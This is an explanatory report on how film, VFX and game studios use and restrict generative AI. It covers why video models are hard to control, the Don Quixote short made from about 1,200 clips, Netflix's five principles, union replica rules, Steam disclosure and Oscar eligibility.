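The early steps determine the composition and large shapes, and the late steps determine the texture. In AInVFX's *From 20-year-old ink drawings to an AI short film*, the maker taught a model one artist's ink style by devoting 30 percent of the training steps, instead of the default 10 percent, to low noise levels, where brushstrokes and ink edges take shape. The maker saw a clear improvement.

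The grid is usually a compressed version of the picture. *Studying Seedance 1 Paper and Testing Out Multi-shot Prompts*, a blogger's notes on an early version of ByteDance's video generator, explains that the model compresses height, width and time together. If a model shrank height and width eightfold and time fourfold, each position in the grid would represent 256 pixels across four frames. A coat button a few pixels wide would share its position with a lot of cloth, which is one reason small details wobble.

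### Why results vary

The prompt "a woman in a dark coat turns round" fits many different shots. It doesn't specify the coat's buttons, the room or the moment she turns, so the random noise the model starts from largely determines which version appears, and new noise produces a different shot from the same words.

Within a shot, the network processes many frames together, which keeps most details steady. But it has no record that a character's coat has five buttons. If an arm passes in front of them, the network has to generate the buttons again when the arm moves away, and four look just as plausible. Separate shots have even less in common, because each starts from its own random noise and only the prompt and any reference material connect them.

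One change to the prompt can alter the whole picture because the prompt affects every part of it at every step. Adding "black" before "coat" slightly alters the first estimate, the next step starts from the altered picture, and the differences can grow. The training pictures also create associations, so if black coats appeared mostly in winter streets, asking for one might make the room look colder.

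### What the next department needs

Besides looking right, generated material has to meet the technical requirements of the departments that use it.

| Requirement | Why a studio needs it | Common problem with generated material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution | A 4K frame has about four times as many pixels as an ordinary HD frame | Enlarging a smaller picture means inventing detail |
| Colour depth | VFX artists often work with 16-bit files, which survive heavy colour changes and can store very bright light | Ordinary 8-bit video has 256 levels per colour channel, so a smooth sky can break into bands |
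| Separate layers | Compositors adjust the actor, smoke and background independently | Everything arrives in one flat picture |
| Editable geometry | Riggers and animators need clean 3D shapes that bend at the joints | A picture has no geometry, and generated 3D models often need rebuilding |
| Real-time performance (games) | At 60 frames per second, the game has under 17 milliseconds to draw each frame | A model may contain far more detail than the game engine can draw in time |

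Developers are working on several of these problems. Luma's Ray3, released in September 2025, can produce 16-bit video. AInVFX's *AI for VFX blog* describes a workflow by the previsualisation supervisor Ersan Musa. It takes one shot from a film, rebuilds its characters, vehicles and set in 3D, and assembles them in a game engine. A user can then walk around the set in a virtual-reality headset. This helps with planning, but a character that looks right in the headset may still be impossible to animate.

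### The odds of getting everything right

Suppose a shot has five features that matter: the face, the coat, the prop, the camera movement and the timing of the turn. If a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right in 59 percent of attempts (0.9⁵). For a scene of ten linked shots, the chance of getting every shot right on the first try is 0.5 percent (0.59¹⁰).

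But artists don't have to accept the first try. If they make k versions of a shot and choose the best, the chance that at least one is fully correct is 1 − (1 − 0.59)ᵏ.

| Versions of each shot | Chance of a correct version of one shot | Chance of a correct version of all ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 83% | 16% |
| 3 | 93% | 49% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 99.9% |

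An artist who stops at the first correct version needs an average of only 17 attempts for the whole scene. Lack of control would be a minor problem if these repeated attempts were its only effect.

Real shots have more than five features, though. With twenty, each still right 90 percent of the time, only 12 percent of attempts succeed. Somebody also has to watch every version closely enough to notice the missing button. And attempts aren't really independent, because if a model can't draw a particular machine properly, the fiftieth version will probably be wrong too. Autodesk, which makes the 3D software Maya, had this kind of problem with its own AI film (Dean, 2026, *Autodesk's own AI film has a continuity error nobody could prompt away*).

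The artist faces the original odds again when generated shots need revision. Suppose the artist has found ten correct shots and the director wants a darker coat. The coat appears in all ten, so generating them again means starting over with a 0.5 percent chance. In a 3D production, the ten shots normally share one coat file, so the artist only has to change it once.

An editing model, which alters an existing picture instead of starting from noise alone, is more likely to succeed. If it makes the requested change 90 percent of the time and preserves each of the other four features 99 percent of the time, 86 percent of edits succeed. But small errors accumulate, and after ten unchecked edits there is a one-in-three chance that at least one of the four features has changed. Black Forest Labs, the developer of the image editor FLUX.1 Kontext, acknowledged in its 2025 paper that many successive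 edits can produce visible flaws.

### Don Quixote and the 1,200 attempts

The Spanish studio Contanimation Films used the AI platform Magnific to make *La triste figura* ("The Sorrowful Figure"), an 11-minute animated short from September 2026. The team generated about 1,200 clips to get the film's 120 shots, according to *Magnific Originals debuta en la animación generativa con IA* (Galán, 2026).

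Víctor Ponce drew the storyboard by hand, and model sheets fixed the characters' costumes, proportions and expressions. The filmmakers then wrote prompts, mostly in Spanish, for the video generator Seedance 2.5, and used the image generator Seedream 5 Pro for characters and other material. Even with these references, capes appeared on the wrong side, swords doubled and the windmills' sails bent out of shape as they turned. Galán reports that the team discarded and retried hundreds of takes because of such errors.

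Ten attempts per shot is far worse than the 1.7 in the five-feature example. A clip would succeed one time in ten if it had five features that each came out right 63 percent of the time, or about 22 that each came out right 90 percent of the time. These figures are rough, because the directors presumably rejected some clips for reasons of taste, and one clip can sometimes supply more than one shot. Other filmmakers report both better and worse rates. *You're using Seedance 2.0 wrong (try this massive time-saver instead)*, a newsletter, describes a team that picked the best three or four cuts from every 20 generations. In Motionographer's *Spotlight on AIdeal™*, a filmmaker says that getting the right result often took hundreds of variations.

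The Don Quixote film was quick to make, even though the team threw away nine clips in ten. Reason Why's *Este corto sobre Don Quijote se ha creado con Magnific* (2026) reports that a team of ten made it in 12 weeks. (Galán writes that it took four months, but the dates he gives, 1 July to 20 September, span just under 12 weeks.) If all ten people worked throughout, they averaged 5.5 seconds of finished film per person per week. On a big animated feature, an animator may complete only a few seconds in a week, and other departments still have to light and composite them.

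The short is a much weaker test of revisions. Its directors, Guillermo Miranda and Javier de la Chica, run the studio, so they could decide when a shot was good enough. A VFX vendor has a client who may still ask for changes at version 14, such as a later turn. Contanimation also describes its filmmakers as "making machines misbehave", and a studio with that attitude can use an unplanned result that a vendor would have to remove.

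Other makers of AI films adapt their writing to the tools. *La inteligencia artificial generativa como recurso primario en la producción audiovisual* (2026) examines films from Gen:48, a contest for short AI films, and concludes that generative AI influences their form and rhythm and encourages narrative structures suited to its abilities and limits. A vendor working from somebody else's script can seldom adapt the story to the tools.

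### Ways to regain control

The simplest method of control is to fix the seed, the number from which a computer produces the starting noise. The same seed, prompt, model and settings should give the same picture again, apart from small differences between machines. But a fixed seed doesn't let a studio change only one part of the picture. With a new word in the prompt, the composition often stays the same while smaller details change. A studio that uses an online model may also be unable to reproduce an old picture after the supplier updates the model.

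Reference images show details that are hard to describe in words. Magnific's *Inside the Candela workflow* describes a film whose makers designed each character down to the scars and freckles, then used those designs to age the same faces across several decades. Keeping track of where people stood remained a recurring problem, since a portrait shows what a character looks like but not where they are in a scene.

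Some teams also repeat the important details in every prompt. The filmmakers in Flick's *Echoes of the Sun* specified that a warrior's sword stayed in her right hand unless a shot required otherwise, because they had to generate the shot again if it appeared in the wrong hand.

Pose and depth guidance lets an artist specify where things should appear in a picture. The artist supplies a stick figure for the actor's pose, or a grey picture in which brightness represents distance, and an extra network steers each denoising step towards it. The best-known version is ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala introduced in 2023. They tested it with maps that marked where each kind of object should appear, then used a separate program to label the generated pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap with the requested map averaged 0.35. The labelling program scored only 0.58 on real photographs,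 so its own errors caused some of the shortfall, but the guidance didn't guarantee an exact match.

A small add-on model can teach a generator one character or style. The usual kind is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves the generator's large tables of numbers unchanged and adds a correction to some of them:

W′ = W + BA

W is an original table, and B and A are two much thinner ones. A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B and A each have a thickness of 16, together they hold about 131,000, or 0.8 percent as many, so training them takes far less memory and time.

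The makers of the animated feature *Where the Robots Grow* (2024) chose LoRAs because training their own model would have been extremely expensive, according to Villén-Higueras and Expósito-Barea. They also wrote a 242-page guide to their prompts. The film is dark throughout, with many reds and blues, and Villén-Higueras and Expósito-Barea suggest that this palette may have been partly a way to hide inconsistencies. A LoRA doesn't settle every detail. In the ink-drawing film, it supplied the style, but the maker still had to keep a child's red hat and an icicle's blue tint consistent across generations.

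An artist can combine these methods in a ComfyUI graph, in which each box performs one step. For the darker coat, one box could load the frames, a second could find the coat, a third could estimate depth so that the folds stay in place, and a fourth could run an editing model on the coat alone. A final box could paste the new coat over the original frames, leaving every other pixel unchanged. The artist can save the graph, rerun it with one setting changed, or give it to a colleague.

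ComfyUI doesn't by itself keep a production confidential. A studio can run a model on its own machines only if the developer lets others download it, and Seedance can't be downloaded. A ComfyUI graph can also send material to an online model.

### What these methods achieve together

*Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, an animated short that Google previewed at the Sundance Film Festival, shows how much control a well-equipped team can get. Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’* explains that the artists first trained custom versions of its Veo and Imagen models on their own paintings. When they then used only text prompts, the results looked like the heroine, Ada, but her movement was "random, uncontrolled, and often bizarre".

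The team therefore stopped relying on text to direct movement. Animators made rough versions of the shots in Maya or the drawing program TVPaint, and the models turned them into finished pictures that followed the same motion. The researchers also built tools for editing one part of a video. In one shot, they marked where Ada needed more hair, and Veo added a tuft that matched the rest. The film still went through several rounds of feedback, and none of its final shots came from a single generation.

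This control depended on skilled animators and on researchers who could alter the models. VFX houses may have plenty of animators, but few have such researchers. The method also reduces what AI saves, because people still do the acting and timing by hand.

Other research from 2025 looked for simpler ways to specify movement. *Go-with-the-Flow*, by Burgert and colleagues, several of them at Netflix's Eyeline, replaces the ordinary starting noise with noise that moves. An artist can drag a cut-out object roughly across the screen, and the program shifts the noise along the same path, which the finished object then tends to follow. *Contrastive Sequential Diffusion Learning* (Ramos, 2025) describes earlier systems for making several scenes in a row. In these, a language model first writes detailed descriptions of each scene and everything in it, so that the video model gets the same description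 each time. Newer designs also store visual features of the characters and backgrounds from earlier shots and retrieve them for later ones.

Video models are improving quickly but still make many errors. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked models to move an object through a small maze without crossing the walls. Veo 2 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 14 percent of the mazes, and its successor, Veo 3, did so on 78 percent. *VideoPhy-2*, by Bansal and colleagues, tested models from early 2025 on prompts describing physical actions. On the hardest prompts, the best model produced a video that matched the prompt and looked physically plausible only 22 percent of the time. Seedance 2.5 is more than a year newer than those models and would probably do better, but the Don Quixote team still had to discard most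 of its clips.

### Why characters are harder than explosions

Sostav lists character animation among the hardest areas for AI. When a building collapses, as in *El Eternauta*, nobody knows where each brick should land, so thousands of versions would satisfy the director. People are much better at judging faces and bodies. Viewers will notice if a smile starts too early, even if they can't explain what is wrong with it.

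Acting also depends on timing that is hard to describe. In *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, the filmmakers cared about the rhythm of Ada's sleepy typing and the comic timing of her expressions. Moving a glance by three frames, an eighth of a second, can change whether a character seems surprised or guilty. An animator can make that change by dragging a keyframe, but no prompt reliably does the same.

A character also has to stay the same for much longer than an explosion does. Don Quixote needs the same face, armour and sword in shot after shot, while each cloud of dust can be new. The trouble with the windmill sails suggests that living things aren't the only difficulty. A sail is rigid and has a known shape, so viewers can see at once when it bends, whereas smoke has no fixed shape.

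Synthetic voices had a similar problem. Galán reports that the Don Quixote team rejected synthetic speech because it handled the drama and Cervantes's old vocabulary badly, and hired two voice actors instead.

AI can do some character work at least as well as conventional 3D animation. Ada's designer wanted her messy bun always to show at the edge of her head and never to cover her face. No solid 3D model can do that from every angle, so an animator would normally have to correct the shape as her head turned. The specially trained Veo model changed the hair smoothly and followed the designer's rule.

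### Is lack of control a limit of the technology?

Lack of control comes largely from how the technology works. If Animum had grouped it with the technical limits that 10 percent of respondents named, between 55 and 65 percent would have named a technical obstacle, depending on how many gave both answers. About as many named intellectual property and the law. Sostav's statement that the main obstacle is not technological therefore depends heavily on how Animum grouped the answers.

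Respondents may instead have blamed the tools and working methods built around the models, and Google's film suggests that better tools and methods help a great deal. How much the lack of control matters also depends on what the studio has promised. A director making a short for YouTube might be delighted with a clip that would fail a vendor's first review because the sword is in the wrong hand.

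## Why do some studios ban generative AI, and what rules do others set?

A ban lets a studio promise clients and customers that no part of its work was made by generative AI, without having to judge each use. It also keeps unreleased material away from AI companies and avoids disputes with performers, artists and fans. But only 15 percent of the Animum survey's respondents work under a total ban. Many large companies allow generative AI for some tasks and require permission for others.

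### From bans to encouragement

Hooded Horse, which publishes the medieval strategy game *Manor Lords*, has one of the strictest policies in games. Its chief executive, Tim Bender, told the games site Kotaku in January 2026 that the company's contracts forbid developers from using AI-generated assets. He also advises developers not to use AI for placeholders, because a forgotten one could end up in the released game, as happened to 11 bit studios.

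In film, public bans tend to cover one production rather than a whole company. For example, the credits of the horror film *Heretic* (2024) include the line "No generative AI was used in the making of this film."

Larian, the Belgian studio behind *Baldur's Gate 3*, bans some uses of generative AI and allows others. In December 2025 its head, Swen Vincke, told Bloomberg that staff used it to explore ideas and write placeholder text. Players and artists objected. In an online Q&A the next month, Vincke said the studio would not use generative AI for concept art on its next game, *Divinity*, and that any model making material for the game would have to be trained on data Larian owned. These rules still allow programmers to use AI every day.

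Netflix requires case-by-case approval for many uses of generative AI. Lionsgate, the studio behind *The Hunger Games*, instead set out in 2024 to give its filmmakers a custom AI tool. IMD, a Swiss business school, describes a deal for an AI company to train a model on Lionsgate's content for use in the studio's upcoming productions.

The South Korean games company Krafton, which publishes *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, openly encourages AI. In October 2025 it declared itself an "AI first" company and said it would spend about 100 billion won (roughly $70 million) on computing hardware for AI.

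### What happens to unreleased material

If an artist uploads a frame from an unreleased film to an online image generator and asks for a stormier sky, the frame goes to the servers of the company that runs the generator. The company may keep the frame, the prompt and the result for weeks, to investigate misuse or to show the artist their past work. Its staff may look at some of this material and, depending on the type of account, the company may train its next model on it.

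The supplier probably won't leak the frame through its model, because models mostly memorise material that appears many times in their training data. But the artist may have broken a confidentiality agreement by sending the frame to a company the client hadn't approved, and the client doesn't have to show that anyone else saw it.

A hacker can also steal any stored copy, or a court can demand it. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times' case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't cover its enterprise customers, which shows why studios care about the type of account as well as the supplier.

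Studios were worried about security at outside companies long before chatbots, and breaches still happen. In August 2024, unfinished Netflix episodes appeared online after someone hacked a post-production partner. Netflix's security guidebook for production crews, *Introduction, Overview, Approach*, covers vendor risks under a separate heading. Using an AI supplier adds another vendor that could be breached, along with any cloud providers it rents computers from.

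A studio can reduce the risk by buying an enterprise account with a contract that forbids training and limits storage, or by running a model on its own computers with a tool such as ComfyUI. Both options cost money and take time to approve. A confidentiality rule most needs to prevent artists with deadlines from using free chatbots instead, which they can open in seconds.

### Why a vendor may follow its strictest client

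A VFX house often works for several studios at once, with the same artists, software and computers. If one client forbids generative AI, the house can keep that client's project separate, with its own tools and staff training. But it then has to prove to the client that nobody brought in files or working habits from other projects, so it is often cheaper to ban AI from all client work.

Client bans can keep adoption low even if most clients allow generative AI. Suppose a vendor has five clients, each with a 30 percent chance of forbidding it. The chance that at least one forbids it is 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵). If the vendor uses a single pipeline for all of them, it will probably have to keep AI out of that pipeline, even though an average of 3.5 of the five clients would have allowed it.

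A studio's rules can also extend through its contractors to their subcontractors. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* notes that Netflix's guidance covers "partner vendors" and that its principles might apply to post-production subcontractors. A small company that cleans up footage for a VFX house may have to follow Netflix's rules even without a contract with Netflix.

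A vendor can stop applying its strictest client's rules to all its work if AI work becomes valuable enough to pay for a second pipeline. Larger vendors will reach that point sooner because they can spread the cost over more projects.

### What the union contracts require

Hollywood's writers and actors negotiate minimum terms with the major studios through two unions, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and SAG-AFTRA. Both won their first detailed rules on generative AI after the 2023 strikes. SAG-AFTRA also represents video game performers, whose current contract took effect in July 2025 after a strike of almost eleven months.

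A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a performer's voice or appearance. The contracts treat it as a continuation of the performer's work.

| Contract | Consent | Pay | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writers (WGA, 2023) | A company can't require a writer to use AI, and a writer needs the company's permission to use it | AI text doesn't count as literary material, so a company can't use it to cut a writer's credit or fee | A company must tell a writer if material that it supplies contains AI text |
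| Screen actors (SAG-AFTRA, 2023) | An actor must agree to a replica after a reasonably specific description of its use | For a replica made with the actor's participation, the producer pays for the days the actor would have worked | The producer must give notice before scanning an actor, and must notify the union before using a fully synthetic performer in a human role |
| Game performers (SAG-AFTRA, 2025) | A performer must agree to a replica, and can suspend consent to new material during a strike | The contract sets minimum rates, with 7.5 times the usual minimum for a replica that generates speech live | The employer must report how it used the replica |

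The games contract still applies and schedules pay rises up to November 2027. The 2023 screen contracts ran until 1 May 2026 for writers and 30 June 2026 for actors, so a production starting now has to check which terms cover its dates. American labour law generally keeps an expired contract's terms in place until the two sides agree on new ones or reach a deadlock, so the 2023 rules remain the starting point.

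The pay rules may discourage replicas more than the consent rules do. A producer who has to pay an actor for the five days a replica "worked" saves on the set, the crew and the schedule, but not on the actor. The writers' rules similarly remove much of the reason to generate a first draft with AI and hire someone cheaply to fix it.

These contracts protect faces, voices and scripts far better than they protect images. A studio needs an actor's consent to copy the actor, but most VFX workers have no union that could object to an AI-generated explosion. The contracts also don't apply everywhere. StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production* points out that Netflix operates in 190 countries, many of them not covered by Hollywood's union agreements. A company's own rules can apply in all of them.

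### Netflix's rules, applied to two requests

In August 2025 Netflix published guidance for filmmakers, production partners and vendors. According to Kidscreen's *Netflix releases guidelines for using generative AI in content production* (2025), it calls generative tools "valuable creative aids when used transparently and responsibly". The guidance then sets out five principles, which Willison (2025) quotes in full:

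1. The output doesn't copy or closely recreate recognisable features of material that the production doesn't own.
2. The tool doesn't store, reuse or train on the production's material.
3. Where possible, people use the tool in a secure business environment.
4. The generated material is temporary and isn't part of what the partner finally delivers.
5. Nobody uses AI to replace or create performances, or to do work that a union contract covers, without consent.

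A partner that answers "no" or "unsure" to any of these must ask its Netflix contact before going ahead, and may need written approval. Broadcast, a British trade magazine, reports that partners should tell Netflix even when they use AI for ideas and reference pictures.

Suppose a production designer wants 20 mood-board pictures of a flooded Lisbon for an unreleased series, and plans to paste the script's description of the city into a free online generator. Suppose also that a VFX house wants to use a model on its own computers to make the lead actor look 20 years younger in 12 finished shots.

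| Principle | Mood board | Younger actor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doesn't copy other people's work | Probably met, if the prompts name no film or artist and somebody checks the pictures | Unsure, because footage of the actor at that age may belong to another studio |
| Tool doesn't store or reuse material | Not met, or unsure | Met, if nothing leaves the building |
| Secure environment | Not met | Met |
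| Temporary material only | Met | Not met |
| Consent for performances | Met, because there are none | Met only if the actor has agreed |

Cartoon Brew lists mood boards among the low-risk uses of generative AI that may need little oversight. However, Cineuropa reports that Netflix's partners must not enter unreleased scripts, production images or cast details into generative tools unless Netflix has cleared it. A designer who needs a mood board of a flooded city for an unreleased script can still use these tools by describing the city in general terms, using a secure account and informing the Netflix contact.

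The VFX house has a secure tool but still needs written approval, because the generated face will appear in the finished series. It also needs the actor's documented consent, which Cineuropa says Netflix requires for significant changes to a performance. If the house adapts its model with frames from the actor's old films, it needs permission from whoever owns those films. Netflix might well agree, since *Happy Gilmore 2* used AI to make characters look younger.

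ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use* reports that partners should also avoid fabricated content that viewers could mistake for real events. An invented news report in a documentary could therefore be a problem even if Netflix owned all the rights to it.

The fourth principle sounds close to a ban on generated final content, but Netflix seems to grant exceptions often, since most of the AI work in its roughly 300 titles was in post-production. Creative Bloq's *Netflix's new AI rules are a bit hypocritical* describes fears that *El Eternauta* put the company on a slippery slope towards generated content. The guidance can't settle that worry because it covers who decides on exceptions, but gives much less detail about how often they should be approved.

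Netflix's system also depends on partners reporting what they do, because Netflix may not be able to tell from a finished shot whether the first sketch came from a free generator. Mark Lezama, a copyright litigator quoted in Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix's AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review*, thought the rules could reduce Netflix's legal and reputational risk, but that their effectiveness would depend on compliance.

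### The Kennedy group's three kinds of AI

Kathleen Kennedy, the producer who ran Lucasfilm until January 2026, has tried to get the industry to agree on what it means by "AI". She and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, organised private meetings of filmmakers, studio executives and technologists from November 2023. Rushfield (2026) reports in *First Look* that the talks grew into an event with 120 participants, which produced the group's first public statement in August 2026.

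Magpie summarises the document, *Human Generative Workflows*, which divides AI into three kinds:

- **Utility and embedded AI** covers technical functions in ordinary software, such as removing noise or cutting out figures.
- **Human generative workflows** put generative models inside professional tools. Artists direct them, train them on their own original work and revise the results in detail.
- **Machine-generative AI** makes voices, performances or stories from prompts alone, as a substitute for human work.

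The document's main example of a human generative workflow is the animated short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*. At the other extreme is a clip that someone generates from a one-sentence prompt and uses unchanged. The Don Quixote short *La triste figura* is harder to classify because people designed it but generated its clips from prompts.

These categories would make better contract terms than "AI" does. A client could allow utility tools freely, require notice of human generative workflows and forbid the rest. An artist at a vendor would then know that a noise-removal plug-in was allowed, which is unclear under a contract that forbids "any AI".

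The document's claims about copyright are much weaker. It treats utility tools as safe for copyright because they solve technical problems, but cleaned-up footage has protection only because people made creative choices when filming it. It also classifies the output of human generative workflows as human-authored, but the US Copyright Office judges each work separately, so a well-designed pipeline doesn't guarantee that its output will qualify.

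The group's members also have their own interests. Mira Lane, Google's vice-president of technology and society, took part in the talks, and Google made the film the document uses as its example. A scheme that treats carefully directed generation as human work suits both a company that sells generative models and directors who want to use them without a scandal. The group may therefore have agreed partly because the strongest opponents had less influence on the text. Magpie doubts that filmmakers, or even studios, will decide these questions.

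### Steam's disclosure rule

Valve, which runs Steam, the largest store for PC games, has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI since January 2024. It distinguishes material made before release, such as a generated texture, from material the game generates during play. For material generated during play, developers must also explain how they prevent illegal output. Steam shows much of the disclosure on the game's store page.

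In January 2026 Valve clarified that its AI disclosure rule covers what players see and hear, including marketing material. Developers don't have to report AI tools that only make their work more efficient. A studio can therefore use a chatbot to write code without having an AI notice on its game's store page, which gives it a reason to allow AI as an aid but ban it from final content.

By July 2025, about 7,800 games on Steam, or 7 percent of its catalogue, disclosed some use of generative AI, according to a count by the consultancy Totally Human Media. Among games released that year, the share was about one in five. Developers report their own AI use, so the true figures are probably higher.

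Tim Sweeney, head of Epic Games, which runs a rival store, has argued that such labels make no sense because nearly all future games will involve AI. His objection is weaker against Valve's clarified rule than against a label that covers every use of AI, since players may still care whether a person drew the pictures they see.

A developer that answers a disclosure question wrongly can later lose awards. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because its makers had used generative AI for some textures. The studio said the textures were placeholders, and it had already removed them from the game. A strict ban on AI-generated placeholders, like the one Hooded Horse recommends, would have prevented this.

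### The Oscars and an AI-made feature

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, has no general ban on AI. In 2025 it took the position that generative AI and other digital tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination", according to its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*. It told voters to consider how central a human was to the creative work.

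For the next Oscars, the Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limits acting nominations to roles that humans demonstrably performed with their consent, and requires screenplays to be written by humans. The Academy can also ask producers how they used generative AI and what humans contributed.

*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film by Zack London made entirely of AI-generated images, tested the animation rules that autumn. CBS News called its release on 4 December the first major theatrical release of a fully AI feature (*First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters*, 2026). The film isn't among the 38 in the Academy's *99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category* (2026), published on 23 November. The list includes no reasons for omissions.

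The likely reason is the Academy's definition of animation. Martins (2026), in *O primeiro filme feito com IA não participará do Oscar*, explains that the rules don't name AI but require humans to create the movement in at least 75 percent of a feature's running time. The Academy's *Rule Seven Special Rules for the Animated Feature Film Award* (2024) had instead specified a "frame-by-frame technique". London's film had no conventional team of animators, and Martins writes that software generated the movement from the team's prompts.

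On that reading, the rule still allows some use of AI. A feature made like *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* would have a much better case for satisfying it, because animators would create the movement and a model would supply the finished look.

The filmmakers reject the idea that nobody made their film. London said that about 31 people worked 60-hour weeks for a year and that human actors performed all the voices, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). But the Academy's question is where the movement came from, and the hours worked don't show that. El Khyat (2026), in *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race*, reports that the producer planned to appeal and that the team had also entered the film for Best Director, Adapted Screenplay and Visual Effects. So the exclusion from one category doesn't bar the film from the Oscars.

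For a studio with an expensive animated film, even a small risk of losing eligibility may outweigh the money saved by using AI. Most large productions can avoid that risk by keeping animators in charge of movement and recording proof that they did the work.

### What audiences object to

People's discomfort with AI depends on what it replaces. Animation Magazine's *New Report from Luminate Predicts Animation Jobs Most Likely to Be Impacted* reports that 46 percent of film and television consumers were uncomfortable with AI replicating living or dead actors, while 30 percent were uncomfortable with its use for illustrations in animation. The magazine gives no sample size, but greater discomfort about actors is plausible and matches the union contracts, which protect performers more than illustrations.

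Keen gamers are far more hostile. Quantic Foundry, which researches players' motivations, surveyed 1,799 gamers in late 2025 and found that 85 percent had a negative view of generative AI in games, with 63 percent choosing the most negative answer. The firm recruits people who have taken its online quiz about gaming, so its respondents are probably more devoted to games than the average buyer. They may also be more likely to write reviews and start campaigns, which would make their opinion matter to studios out of proportion to their number.

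Viewers sometimes notice AI even when it isn't labelled. In *Hollywood Is in Love With AI*, Cheng (2026) interviewed a 22-year-old who recognised generated animation in Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* and found it "really off-putting". Roth's admission that the film used AI drew heavy criticism on social media. Such stories leave out viewers who didn't notice the generated shots they saw.

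Sales have differed from what opinion surveys suggest. *Arc Raiders*, which uses synthetic voices, had sold more than 12 million copies by January 2026. In China, the AI-made feature *Sanxingdui: Future Past* failed at the box office in October 2026, Martins reports. Neither result isolates the effect of AI, since people also buy a game because their friends play it and avoid a film because it looks dull. But *Arc Raiders* shows that a game can sell well despite a controversy over AI voices. Fear of a boycott is therefore a weak reason to ban AI entirely, though a somewhat better reason to keep it away from actors' faces and voices.

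### The arguments over bans

The best argument for a ban is that it takes little staff time to administer. Suppose a film has 2,000 effects shots, somebody proposes AI for a tenth of them, and each request takes an hour to review. Reviewing them all would take one specialist 200 hours, or five weeks. Netflix can easily afford that, but a small publisher with a dozen games in development and no specialist may sensibly prefer to ban AI with one sentence in its contracts.

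A ban can also help a studio hire and keep artists. Animation Magazine reports that many artists regard generative AI as "dirty" technology, built from their work without permission, and that concept artists are especially opposed. If a studio's reputation depends on its artists, losing three of the best could cost it more than AI would save.

A total ban, however, is hard to define, because ordinary editing software now contains generative functions that an artist may use without thinking of them as AI. A total ban also rules out the safest uses, such as writing a script to rename files.

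If a studio bans generative AI, its competitors may work faster. Samira Bakhtiar of Amazon Web Services told Semafor that generative AI was reducing filmmaking to fewer steps, though her company sells computing to studios that use it. In the British Film Institute's announcement of a report on AI, its research director, Rishi Coupland, expects faster production and new voices but warns that AI could displace skilled workers and weaken the industry's business models. If he is right on both counts, a studio that bans AI protects its own artists' jobs only while it can still compete for work.

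Critics also argue that bans lead artists to use AI secretly. An artist who can't use a secure company account may turn to a personal one, which exposes the unreleased material that the ban was supposed to protect. To hide this, the artist may also destroy the prompts and early versions that would show who made what. In a 2024 survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, Microsoft and LinkedIn found that 78 percent of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. But few of them worked in film or games, many presumably had no ban to evade, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells AI tools that employers can approve.

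The Animum survey can't confirm the claim either. Of its respondents, 63 percent use AI and 15 percent work under a ban. The users could all be among the other 85 percent, in which case about three quarters of that group would use AI. To find hidden use, a researcher would have to ask people at studios with bans, anonymously, whether they use AI on their own accounts.

A studio that worries about hidden use can keep its ban on generated material in finished work while giving staff a secure chatbot for scripts and research. Staff would then be much less tempted to use personal accounts, though an artist who is late with a concept painting would still have some reason to cheat.

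## Will AI be part of big-budget production by 2031?

AI is already part of big-budget production in a weak sense, since game studios use it to write code and Netflix has released series with generated images in them. By that standard, the 85 percent of Animum's respondents who expect AI to be part of big-budget production by 2031 could already claim to be right. Predicting how much of the most expensive films and games AI will make by then is much harder. For games, 2031 is also soon, because a big game approved in 2027 may not come out until 2032.

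### What would count as the forecast coming true

Sostav describes the forecast and the 17 percent finding in almost the same words. Few large studios now use AI "directly in production processes", and 85 percent of respondents expect AI to be "integrated into the production processes" of high-budget films and games by 2031. If Animum used the same words in both questions, respondents expect a rare practice to become normal. But Sostav's description of the forecast omits "directly". If that reflects a looser question, respondents may have had much more limited uses of AI in mind.

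| What "integrated" could mean | Late 2026 | End of 2031 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most big productions use at least one approved AI tool, such as a coding assistant | True of games, on the VAIA report's figures, but unclear for film | Nearly certain |
| Some big-budget releases contain AI-made final content | True | Already met |
| Most big-budget releases contain some AI-made final content | Unknown for film, probably false for games | Likely for film, roughly even odds for games |
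| AI makes most of what the audience sees in most big-budget releases | False | Unlikely |

The last column is a judgement, and only the two lower rows are worth arguing about. Some of AI's promoters would be content with the top row. *The Real AI Revolution in Hollywood Isn't on Screen* (Lai, 2026) argues that AI is best used to speed up workflows, not to replace creative vision. Lai works for Google Cloud, which sells AI services for such workflows. Audiences may never notice AI if it spreads this way.

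The 85 percent is the share of respondents who expect AI to be integrated into big-budget production by 2031, not the probability that it will be. Every respondent might have answered yes even if each thought the chance was only 60 percent. Sampling error alone means the share among all such professionals could be anywhere from 77 to 91 percent. At least 68 of the 85 who expect integration work at studios that have not put AI into production, so most were predicting a change rather than describing their own workplace.

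### The Los Angeles Times count of job advertisements

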